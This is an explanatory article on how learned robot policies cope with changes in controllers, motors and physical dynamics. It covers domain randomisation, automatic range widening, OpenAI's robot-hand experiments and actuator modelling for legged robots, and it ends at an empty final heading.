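# Robustness of Learned Agent Behaviour to Changes in Actions, Controllers and Dynamics

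## What can vary beneath a goal, and how robustness to it is measured

Robustness to changes in actions, controllers and dynamics is a learned agent's ability to keep reaching its goal when something between its decisions and their effects changes. A learned agent is a robot or program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Its goal might be to put a cup on a shelf or to book a flight using software tools. The goal does not specify which kind of command the agent issues, what turns the command into movement, how strong the motors are, or what the booking tool is called. Engineers constantly change such things, and although the new version often serves the goal as well as the old one, the learned behaviour may still fail.

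Most of the evidence comes from robotics. Training on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers train a policy in simulation and then run it on the physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. This always changes the policy's conditions somewhat, because no simulator matches the real robot exactly.

The policy is the function, learned in training, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) defines behaviour cloning as learning a mapping from observations to actions from recorded demonstrations. Neither method, on its own, rewards success with a motor or controller that never appeared in training.

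### The chain from goal to motion

A robot's policy seldom drives the motors directly. It usually sends commands such as "move this joint to 30 degrees" to a low-level controller, a fixed program that works out the torque. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that real robots rarely accept raw torque commands. Commands instead pass through one or more control layers, which usually run in the vendor's closed firmware and often include hidden filters and rate limits. General-purpose simulators leave out the lowest of these layers.

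The layers also run at different speeds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy issues a desired pose for the end of the robot arm 10 times a second, and the controller sends torques to the joints 500 times a second to carry it out. Even a careful transfer from simulation to a real robot can involve two slightly different controllers. The same project enforces torque limits only on the real robot, because clipping the torques in simulation had made learning worse.

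Any link in this chain can vary. The action space, the set of commands a policy may issue, can consist of joint positions, joint velocities or torques. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a driver, whose actions could be described as movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The controller can respond sharply or softly to the same command. The dynamics, the rule by which the world changes after an action, depend on masses, friction, delay and motor strength. Some of these drift during use, for example as a sagging battery lowers the maximum torque a joint can deliver. The body can also differ in the length of a limb or the number of joints. For a software agent, the corresponding link is the interface. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Agents and Environments* lists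 both moving the links of an arm and sending a post command to a website among an agent's possible actions. A website can rename its commands without changing what they do.

### A joint under load

The commonest low-level controller in robot learning is the position controller, also called a PD controller (for proportional and derivative). Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give its law as

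τ = Kp (q_d − q) + Kd (q̇_d − q̇) + g(q)

where τ is the torque, q the joint's position, q_d the position that the policy asks for, and the dotted symbols the matching velocities. The term g(q) cancels the weight of the arm. The two constants are the gains: Kp sets the stiffness and Kd the damping. The joint behaves as though a spring and a damper tied it to the commanded position.

The spring makes the effect of a gain easy to calculate. For a joint that slides along a rail, stiffness is measured in newtons per metre. If the joint carries a constant load of 5 N that the controller does not correct for, it comes to rest where the spring's pull equals the load. Its distance from the target is then the load divided by the stiffness, which is 5 cm at 100 N/m and 1 cm at 500 N/m. Damping does not affect this distance because it acts only while the joint is moving. Xiang (2024), in lecture slides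 on motion control, shows the same leftover error for a single joint under gravity, then turns to a controller with a third term that accumulates past error.

Now compare several ways of commanding this joint. The distances in the table are where it comes to rest relative to the goal.

| How the target is set | Stiffness 100 N/m | Stiffness 500 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Target placed at the goal | 5 cm short | 1 cm short |
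| Replay of a command that worked at 100 N/m (target 5 cm past the goal) | at the goal | 4 cm too far |
| Replay of a command that worked at 500 N/m (target 1 cm past the goal) | 4 cm short | at the goal |
| Target shifted by the error observed at rest, and kept there | at the goal | at the goal |

A recorded command ends in the right place only if the spring's stiffness hasn't changed since the recording. A policy that measures the remaining error can correct for a change without knowing the stiffness. The resting position moves one centimetre for each centimetre that the target moves, so shifting the target by the error closes the gap at either stiffness. This works only if the policy adds the shift to its previous target. If it instead sets the target to the goal plus the current error each time, the correction shrinks along with the error and half the gap remains, 2.5 cm in one case and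 0.5 cm in the other.

According to Bronars and colleagues, a controller's gains determine how the robot responds when it follows a fixed trajectory. When a policy reacts to the current state, however, the controller becomes an interface through which the policy acts, and the policy can produce the same outward behaviour at many different gains. This point about mechanics is separate from their measurements of how gains affect training. Their paper also gives a formula for adapting recorded commands to a new stiffness. With the joint at rest, the new command is the desired position plus the holding force divided by the new stiffness, so an engineer must know these values to rewrite the recording.

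### Writing the variation down

The standard mathematical description of an agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A robot's sensors usually capture only part of the state, so its policy works from observations instead.

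The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily, which puts a robot's motors and linkages outside the agent. A fixed low-level controller is outside the agent for the same reason, so retuning one of its gains changes the transition rule even if the arm, the cup and the shelf stay the same.

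Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, collect everything of this kind into a list of parameters, ξ (xi): masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on. The performance of a policy π under one setting of the list is its expected return,

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a single 1 for finishing the task, and γ equals 1, then J is simply the probability of success. A robust policy is one for which J stays high as ξ moves. For the loaded joint ξ contains the stiffness and the load.

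*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses a common version of the notation in which every setting has the same states and actions, and only the transition rule differs. This version fits changes in stiffness and friction, but not a switch from position commands to torque commands. After that switch, an output of 0.3 that used to mean an angle means a torque, so it makes little sense to test whether the old policy is robust unless something translates between the two.

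### Training on one setting or on many

One way to handle an uncertain ξ is system identification, which fits the simulator's parameters to data from the real machine, typically by minimising the simulator's prediction error. The agent then trains in the fitted simulator. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the parameters of a single robot shift with temperature, humidity, position and wear. Early methods used linear regression because the equations for rigid bodies are linear in certain combinations of mass, inertia and length, but Muratore and colleagues report that the fitted values could be physically implausible.

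Domain randomisation takes the uncertainty into the training. The designer picks a probability distribution p(ξ) over settings and looks for the policy with the best average:

maximise E[ J(π, ξ) ] over π, with ξ sampled from p(ξ)

*Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in practice, the simulator samples a new ξ at the start of each training episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Muratore and colleagues call this the most common scheme but say it has no rigorous theoretical justification. Its appeal is practical, since resampling at every step would greatly increase the variance of the learning signal and could make objects jump. Randomising a simulator is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics to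 Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and actuators.

The objective depends on p, so a policy may have had no practice with a real robot whose friction lies outside the chosen range. The objective is also an average, so a policy that always succeeds under nine equally likely settings and always fails under the tenth scores 90%, the same as a policy that succeeds nine times in ten under every setting. If failure in the tenth setting is a concern, one can instead maximise the lowest J over a set of settings, which is the worst-case objective.

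### Keeping the policy or training a new one

Robustness experiments use one of two designs, whose results are easy to confuse. A fixed-policy test changes ξ without retraining the policy. A retraining test trains a new policy under each condition and compares the policies' performance.

Machine-learning researchers call the fixed-policy test zero-shot generalisation. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it strictly, requiring that the policy gets no further training and that training uses no data from the test environments. A good design also tests separately inside and outside the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses one set of parameter values for training, another for testing inside the training range, and a third for testing outside it, with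 no value in more than one set. A single pooled score could hide the difference, since a policy can perform well at masses between those it trained on and still fail badly at a mass slightly beyond them.

Bronars and colleagues ran retraining tests, training a separate policy for each combination of stiffness and damping to see which combinations made learning easy. For reinforcement learning, they also retuned the training settings each time. This matters because settings carried over from one controller can suit another badly, and the experimenter would then mistake the effect of poor settings for a fault in the controller.

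The loaded joint shows how the two test designs can give different results. A command recorded at 100 N/m fails the fixed-policy test at 500 N/m by 4 cm, but a new command recorded at 500 N/m works perfectly, so the method passes the retraining test. An engineer choosing a controller for a new project mainly wants the retraining result. Someone who has to replace a broken motor on a working robot needs the fixed-policy result, which can't be inferred from successful retraining.

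### Putting a number on the loss

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the agent completes the task. Comparing the rate before and after a change gives either the drop in percentage points or the fraction retained. These two measures can rank policies differently. A policy that goes from 90% to 60% loses 30 points and one that goes from 30% to 20% loses 10, but both retain two thirds of their original success rate.

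Kirk and colleagues observe that the drop in performance from training to testing is zero for a model at chance level in both, and that a drop of zero proves little if the test conditions happen to be easier. They recommend reporting the drop alongside test performance, never in its place. The success rate does not show where or why trials failed, so it does not distinguish a policy whose failures are harmless pauses from one whose failures break the gripper.

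For transfer to hardware, Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that are often confused. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A policy that tolerates the mismatch can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, so they aim to reduce the performance gap. But by their definition, a policy that fails in both environments has a performance gap of zero, so the caution about chance-level policies applies here too.

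Muratore and colleagues describe the simulation optimisation bias, which measures how far performance on the sampled training simulators overstates performance on new simulators from the same distribution. The bias is always optimistic, and on average it shrinks as the number of training simulators grows. It arises even when the distribution is chosen correctly and no real robot is involved.

Two further measures assess the simulator more than the policy. One takes several policies and correlates their scores in simulation with their scores on the robot. A correlation near 1 lets a developer rank policies in simulation with some confidence, but the policies may still score much lower on the robot. If every policy scored exactly 30 points lower there, the correlation would still be perfect. The other measure, offline replay error, feeds the actions recorded on the real robot into the simulator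 and averages the squared distance between the real and simulated states. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it as a diagnostic that needs no new robot trials, and regard a high value as a strong sign of a reality gap. However, the replayed actions do not respond to the simulated state, so the measure would include the full effect of a wrong stiffness in the loaded joint, even error that a policy with feedback would have removed. A high replay error is therefore good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate, but much weaker evidence against the policy.

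### How a policy can survive a change

A policy can pass a fixed-policy test in quite different ways. The word "robust" covers several of them, as Muratore and colleagues complain. It can mean countering outside disturbances quickly or tolerating errors in a model's parameters.

The policy may use a strategy whose outcome does not depend on the parameter. Suppose the goal position of the sliding joint lies against a hard stop. If the policy sets a target 10 cm beyond the stop, the joint reaches the goal at either stiffness, without sensing or correction. The success rate is the same, but the joint presses on the stop with 5 N at the lower stiffness and 45 N at the higher one, which matters if the stop is fragile. Such strategies are simple, but many tasks do not permit them.

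Correction by feedback has fewer requirements. The policy in the table does not need a value for the load or the stiffness, and it would handle a load of 7 N just as well. But the policy can correct an error only after the error appears. If a robot is in the wrong place when it releases a ball, it cannot correct the release afterwards. And if the delay between command and response is long enough, the policy keeps correcting an error that it has already dealt with.

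A policy can correct the error in advance by inferring the parameter. For example, a policy with memory can detect that the joint stopped 5 cm short on its first movement and add 5 cm to every later target. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) frames the problem this way, with a hidden parameter that stays constant within an episode and an agent that infers it from its interaction history without retraining. Engineers have long used a similar method, adaptive control, which changes the controller's own constants during operation. The learned policies that Muratore and colleagues review instead take an estimate of the parameters as an additional input. Their weights stay frozen while their commands change, so they still meet the conditions of a fixed-policy test.

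These routes can coexist in one network. Tiboni and colleagues note that policies with memory, trained under domain randomisation, can infer the dynamics implicitly. The success rate alone is not enough to tell whether a policy does this or uses cautious movements that work whatever the dynamics. To find out, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by erasing the memory halfway through a trial or by changing a dynamics parameter after the policy has had time to adjust to it.

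An agent can also infer only what the evidence it has collected supports. A joint that rests 5 cm short of its target may be carrying 5 N on a spring of 100 N/m or 25 N on a spring of 500 N/m, and both cases need the same correction as long as the load stays the same. If the load increases by 5 N, the first joint needs a correction of 10 cm and the second needs 6 cm.

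## A robot hand trained on randomised physics

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI, initially with UC Berkeley, tested how well policies trained in simulators with randomised physics worked on physical robots. They began with an arm that pushed a puck and ended with a humanoid hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The policies trained only in simulation, and their weights stayed fixed in every trial on the hardware.

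### Pushing a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck to a random target on a table. A push succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. The policy output offsets from the current joint angles, and a position controller turned them into motion.

The simulator randomised 95 parameters. They covered the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass, friction and damping, the height of the table, the controller's gains, the time between actions, and sensor noise. Most kept one value for a whole episode. The time between actions was nominally 40 milliseconds, but the simulator added a random delay at every step as a crude model of the real controller's delays. The added delay averaged 1 to 8 milliseconds, depending on the episode.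 Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same joint targets.

The researchers compared a recurrent policy with several feedforward policies, which act only on their current input. The recurrent policy used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network layer that carries an internal state from one step to the next.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
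|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward, given the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Feedforward | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Feedforward, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation made the larger difference, raising the feedforward policy's success rate on the real arm from zero to 67%. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the feedforward policy succeeded in 8 of its 12 real trials, and three more successes would have put it level with the LSTM. Trials on the real arm also lasted 200 steps, compared with 100 in simulation, so a policy had more time to correct a bad push.

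Peng and colleagues then retrained the LSTM policy with one kind of randomisation switched off at a time. On the real arm, success fell from 89% to 64% when the link masses were constant in training, to 48% with constant puck friction, to 29% with constant timing and to 25% without sensor noise. Randomising the timing and sensor noise therefore mattered most, and randomising the masses mattered less. They did not test a policy trained with constant controller gains, so the experiment doesn't show how much randomising the gains contributed.

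In the last test, the researchers attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which reduced its friction with the table. The LSTM policy succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as before. The simulated friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5 during training, so the puck probably stayed within the training conditions even with the packet attached.

### Turning a block in the hand

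In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 tendon-driven joints. The policy had to turn a block on the palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a requested orientation. After each success, it immediately received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 consecutive successes. The score was the number of consecutive successes in the trial.

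This time the researchers began with system identification, fitting 264 parameter values to recorded movements of the real fingers. They then randomised around the fitted values, within narrower ranges than in the puck experiment.

| Parameter | Puck pushing (2017) | Block turning (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.25 to 4 times default | 0.5 to 1.5 times default |
| Mass of the object | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | 0.5 to 1.5 times default |
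| Friction | coefficient of 0.1 to 5 (puck) | 0.7 to 1.3 times default (all surfaces) |
| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times default | 0.3 to 3 times default |
| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times default | 0.75 to 1.5 times default (stiffness term) |
| Size of the object | not randomised | 0.95 to 1.05 times default |

Andrychowicz and colleagues also made small random changes to gravity and the joint limits. They added rough versions of effects that the simulator lacked: slack in the tendons, noise in the actions, random pushes on the block, tracking markers that briefly vanish, and an 80-millisecond delay that affected each actuator with a probability of one half.

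To find out which of these additions mattered, they trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that wear on the hand would affect all five alike.

| Training condition | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No physics randomisation | 2 | 3.5 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
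| No randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 |

The fully randomised policy's trials ranged from 1 success to 50, so its lead over the policy trained without observation noise could easily be chance. Its lead over the other three conditions is much less likely to be chance. The motion-capture system that tracked the block had little noise anyway. When cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out observation noise in training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Without randomisation, the policy learned the task in about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing, while reaching the same performance with full randomisation took about 100 years, or 50 hours. Randomisation also did not close the gap between simulation and the real hand, since the policy with a median of 13 on the real hand had a median of 50 in simulation.

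Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried policies without memory. These reached medians of 3.5 and 3 on the real hand, against 13 for the LSTM, and often got stuck until time ran out. But the researchers did not interleave the trials in this comparison, and the hand kept breaking, with repairs that often changed its behaviour. When the team ran the same LSTM policy on its updated hand for the 2019 study, the mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0, slightly below the means of 4.7 and 4.6 that the memoryless policies had scored in 2018. A change of hardware can therefore make as much difference as was attributed to memory.

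The simulations give better support for the idea that memory lets a policy infer the dynamics. The memoryless policy learned as fast and as well as the LSTM with no randomisation, but fell behind with full randomisation.

Some failures came more from the robot's body or from gaps in the simulation. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist downwards, and a policy trained with that joint locked reached a median of 28.5 rotations in a row. Edges of the object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the policy reached a median of 5. With a sphere, the team never got more than a few rotations in a row, possibly because the simulator had not varied any parameters that govern rolling.

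### Ranges that widen by themselves

In the 2018 work, people chose the ranges, and tuning them took months of going back and forth between simulator and robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which sets the ranges according to how well the policy is doing. It works as follows:

1. Every parameter starts at its calibrated value, with a range of zero width.
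2. The algorithm picks one parameter and one end of its range at random. It sets the parameter exactly to that end and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. The policy runs for an episode, and the algorithm records the number of successes in a list for that end of the range.
4. Once the list holds 240 results, the algorithm averages them. If the average is 20 or more, it moves that end outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end inwards. Otherwise the end stays put. The list then starts again from empty.

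About half of all episodes are such tests at an edge. The rest draw every parameter from inside its range, and the policy trains on both kinds.

Each step changes the cube's size by only about 0.3%. By the end of training, the simulated cube measured between 4.9 and 6.6 cm, around a default of 5.7 cm, which at that rate takes about fifty net steps in each direction. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². The algorithm sets only one parameter at a time to the edge of its range, so a range can widen without the policy having coped with several extremes at once.

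Akkaya and colleagues first tried ADR on the block, training one policy with ADR and another with the hand-chosen ranges of 2018, for the same time and with the same settings. In simulation the two performed similarly, averaging 40.5 successes with ADR and 42.5 with the hand-chosen ranges. On the real hand they averaged 13.3 and 2.7, so a developer who saw only the simulated scores would have picked the worse policy. The best ADR policy, trained for much longer and on more computers, averaged 32.0 on the real hand, with a median of 42.

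This comparison somewhat favours ADR, because the team had changed the hand since 2018 without retuning the old ranges to match. It did not test ADR against freshly tuned ranges, though avoiding that retuning was much of ADR's purpose. Policies also learned faster when the ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start, and the wider the starting ranges, the slower the learning.

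Training with ADR still required a good simulator. The outer two joints of each finger bend together, and the original simulation modelled this badly. On a simplified cube, a better model and a new calibration raised the mean number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3, although results varied a lot between the ten trials.

### The Rubik's Cube

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves for solving the puzzle from the state of the cube. The learned policy only carried them out, one subgoal at a time. Each subgoal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

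The published success rates measure only this physical part. In each of ten trials, the researchers put a solved cube in the hand and had it perform the same scramble, which by symmetry is as hard as undoing one. The scramble took 43 subgoals, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips. Because the sequence was fixed, the solver had nothing to compute, and every failure came from handling or sensing. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one subgoal.

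| Policy | Source of the face angles | Mean subgoals | Half scramble (22) | Full scramble (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, best policy | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, best policy | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

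With ten trials, a 20% success rate means two successes. The best policy came within one subgoal of completing the full scramble in one trial and the half scramble in another, so the percentages could easily have been higher. If every subgoal had the same independent chance of success, the hand would need to be about 96% reliable on each one to finish all 43 even 20% of the time.

The last two rows compare the same policy under two methods of sensing, to separate the effect of sensing from that of handling. Cameras located the cube in both cases, but in most experiments sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles too, its mean fell by half and it never completed the scramble.

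The researchers also tested the hand under disturbances it had not met in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, tying the fingers changes what a command to a finger can achieve, and the blanket affects only what the cameras see. Akkaya and colleagues report that the policy still managed several rotations and flips under each disturbance, but they did not count successes, so we can't tell how much performance the hand lost.

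### Does the policy adapt during a trial?

Akkaya and colleagues argue that their policy learns while it is running, which they call "emergent meta-learning". They mean only that the LSTM's internal state comes to reflect the dynamics of the particular cube and hand, without a separate module to estimate them.

To test the claim, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took longest, and after several more the time settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. This speed-up proves little by itself, because the cube starts in a random position and the hand may need time to get a good hold of it. So the researchers also intervened after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways.

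The researchers erased the policy's memory by resetting the LSTM's state, and left the hand, the cube and the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and then the times came down again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero, presumably because the cube was already sitting well in the hand. Since only the memory had changed, something in it must have been making the flips faster, but this may not all have been knowledge of the dynamics. The policy receives positions but no velocities, so its memory may also track how fast things are moving. It may hold the constant sensor errors that the simulator draws for each episode, too.

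**Changing the physics.** The researchers drew new values for all the randomised parameters and left the policy's memory intact. Flips slowed, then sped up again. Failures rose more than they had after the memory reset, as one would expect if the policy was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.

The rise in failures may have another cause. Trials with very difficult physics tend to end before the tenth flip, so the surviving trials have easier physics than average. Drawing new physics values brings the difficult cases back, so even a policy that could not adapt would fail more often at first, and less often once those trials had ended. Akkaya and colleagues knew of this problem and calculated the flip times only from trials that completed all 50 flips. The failure rates include every trial, so they are weaker evidence of adaptation than the flip times.

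**Disabling a joint.** The researchers stopped one random joint from moving, a fault not listed among the training randomisations. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the drop-out effect may again explain part of the decline. The policy never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint was broken from the start. They suggest that it may have become unable to revise its earlier estimates, or may just have needed more time.

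In a separate experiment to test what the LSTM's memory contained, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the LSTM's state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial but exceeded 80% within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In the block task, policies trained on wider ranges stored more information about size, with prediction accuracy rising from 68% to 83%.

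A successful prediction shows that the policy's memory contains the information, but not that the policy uses it. The memory reset shows that the policy uses its memory without identifying which contents matter. Together, the two results make a good case that the policy adapts in simulation. The experiments don't include the same interventions on a memoryless policy, which would show how much of the pattern appears without any adaptation. The observations on the real hand are only informal. The policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after being stuck on a rotation for a while. The researchers guess that after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube, the memory no longer held the information needed for a flip.

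### Dexterous hands in 2026

Researchers still randomise the physics for robot hands. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) contrasts walking robots, where training in simulation has led to widespread industrial use, with manipulation inside the hand, which it calls "challenging and not fully addressed". It focuses on two sources of mismatch between simulation and reality, contact modelling and actuator behaviour.

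ADR also remains in use. *AnyViewDex* (2026) describes a teacher policy that trains while physics parameters vary more and more over 50 levels of difficulty. The teacher has access to information that only the simulator can supply. A student policy then learns from the teacher while the simulator varies the images, masses, friction and controller gains.

Other projects put more weight on measuring the hand first, as the 2018 team had done. *Ego2Real* (2026) starts with system identification and uses randomisation to cover the remaining errors, namely those in the joints' zero positions, the delay in commands, and the way passive joints follow driven ones. Randomisation ranges are now often set for a particular task. *Beyond Binary* (2026) varies the mass of a peg between 30 and 40 grams for insertion and the mass of a ball between 50 and 250 grams for balancing.

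*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on actuators. In training, a random mask leaves some joints acting on an out-of-date command while the others receive the current one, so the policy must learn to keep hold of the object when some joints respond late or not at all. The project found that this helped transfer to the real hand more than any other measure it tested. The main problems on that hand were lagging motors, slack in the mechanism and occasional lost commands. Training varied the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints by only 20% in either direction. Nine years earlier, the puck experiment had similarly found that keeping timing constant in training greatly reduced performance.

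The closest recent counterpart to the OpenAI hand is *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a tendon-driven hand with a policy for handling a cube. Training varied the friction of the fingertips and joints, the joints' zero positions, and the cube's inertia and centre of mass. The cube's own friction and mass stayed constant because the software overwrote the random values before they took effect. The developers list both as not randomised, to avoid claiming robustness that the policy was not trained for. The policy ran on the real hand unchanged, but the developers had to adjust the cable scaling and the fingers' resting pose manually.

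## Walking robots: randomising the dynamics or modelling the motors

OpenAI's robot hand used both a calibrated simulator and randomised physics. Researchers who train walking robots have disagreed about which of the two matters more. Some rely on domain randomisation, while others focus on making the simulator accurate, especially in how it turns commands into torque, and randomise sparingly or not at all. Walking is a hard test for both approaches. Tan, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Sim-to-Real* (2018) that the robot's feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground, and each switch can magnify a small modelling error into a quite different movement.

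### Correcting the simulator first

Tan and colleagues trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors in each leg, to trot and gallop. A policy trained in the standard simulator fell over immediately on the real robot. They traced the problem mainly to errors in how the simulator modelled the motors and timing.

The simulator's built-in position controller worked out what each joint's angle would be at the end of a time step, whereas the real controller can react only to the angle now. With high gains, the simulated motors stayed stable and the real ones could oscillate. The researchers replaced the built-in controller with an electrical model of the motor:

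τ = Kt · I, where I = (V − Kt · q̇) / R

The torque τ is proportional to the current I, with a constant Kt taken from the motor's specification. The current depends on the applied voltage V, the resistance R, and the opposing voltage that the motor generates as it spins at speed q̇. This model still overestimated the torque at high currents, because the torque of a real motor levels off as the current rises. As a result, the real robot often sank to the floor under commands that worked in simulation. Replacing the linear relation between torque and current with a measured curve fixed the problem.

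Initially, the simulated sensors had no delay, but on the real robot the policy received observations that were 15 to 19 milliseconds old. The researchers measured this delay by sending a motor a brief voltage spike and timing how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. They then added the same delay to the simulator.

They also took a Minitaur apart to weigh and measure it. Rotational inertia, a body's resistance to being turned, is hard to measure, so they estimated it by assuming each part had uniform density. They randomised mass between 80% and 120% of its default, and inertia, which they were less sure of, between 50% and 150%. They also varied motor strength, battery voltage, delay and floor friction. Every 1.2 seconds, the simulator could knock the robot off balance with a push of 130 to 220 N.

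To compare the two remedies, they trained 100 controllers under each condition and ran the best three on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in the uncorrected simulator performed badly on the robot, with or without random pushes in training. Controllers trained with pushes in the corrected simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made transfer fail. Randomisation still reduced the reality gap, and the best condition combined it with observations of only the body's tilt and how fast the tilt was changing. In all nine runs under that condition, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling. Adding the motor angles to the observations improved scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot.

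In simulation, Tan and colleagues compared two fixed controllers, one trained with randomisation and one without, while varying the body's inertia from 50% to 150% of its default value. The controller trained with randomisation performed about equally well throughout. The other could lose much of its performance when the inertia differed from the default, but its best performance was higher. They plotted the returns but did not report the numbers, so the exact size of the difference in peak performance is unknown.

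Varying each of the other parameters in turn gave the same pattern. Randomisation lowered both the spread and the average of the returns across test conditions. The average probably fell because randomised training maximises the average return over the training conditions, which were harder than the tests. Training varied all the parameters together and added pushes, whereas the tests varied one parameter at a time.

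### A motor model learned from data

A short formula could describe Minitaur's motors because they drive its joints directly. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, has a spring between each motor and its joint, and an earlier hand-built model of this kind of actuator needed nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to imitate the actuator instead.

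This actuator network computes the torque at one joint from the position error (the commanded angle minus the actual angle) and the joint's velocity, each taken now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. The older values let the network estimate the internal state of the motor and its controller, which sensors can't read directly.

The training data took less than four minutes to collect. The robot moved its feet in waves of varying size at 1 to 25 cycles per second while people disturbed it by hand. With 12 identical joints recorded 400 times a second, this gave over a million samples. During policy training, the network sits between the policy and the physics engine:

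1. The policy reads the robot's state and the recent history of its joints, and outputs a target angle for each joint.
2. The actuator network combines each target with that joint's recent errors and velocities, and outputs a torque.
3. The physics engine applies the 12 torques to a model of the rigid body and computes the next state.
4. The new errors and velocities join the history, and the cycle repeats.

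On the real robot, the actual motors replace the network. The network therefore models everything between a target angle and the resulting torque, including the low-level controller, communication delays, friction and the spring. Its average error was 0.97 N m on movements produced by the finished policies. An ideal motor model, which assumes the motors can deliver any torque instantly, was off by 5.74 N m on the same movements.

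Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal model and with a hand-built analytical model that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the models got the delays wrong.

This is strong evidence for modelling the motors, but it doesn't settle whether that works better than randomising the dynamics. All the policies trained on 30 versions of the robot's body, with link masses varied by up to 15%, so randomising the body did not make up for a poor motor model. The researchers did not randomise the parameters of the analytical motor model, such as its delays, which would have tested randomisation more directly. They also did not train a policy with the actuator network and a single fixed body, so we don't know how much the 30 bodies contributed.

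With the finished policies, the robot ran at 1.5 m/s, beating its previous record of 1.2 m/s. Over three months, its weight changed by roughly 2 kg and it received a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. Hwangbo and colleagues report that the policies kept working through these changes without modification, although they give no measurements for this.

### Transfer without randomised dynamics

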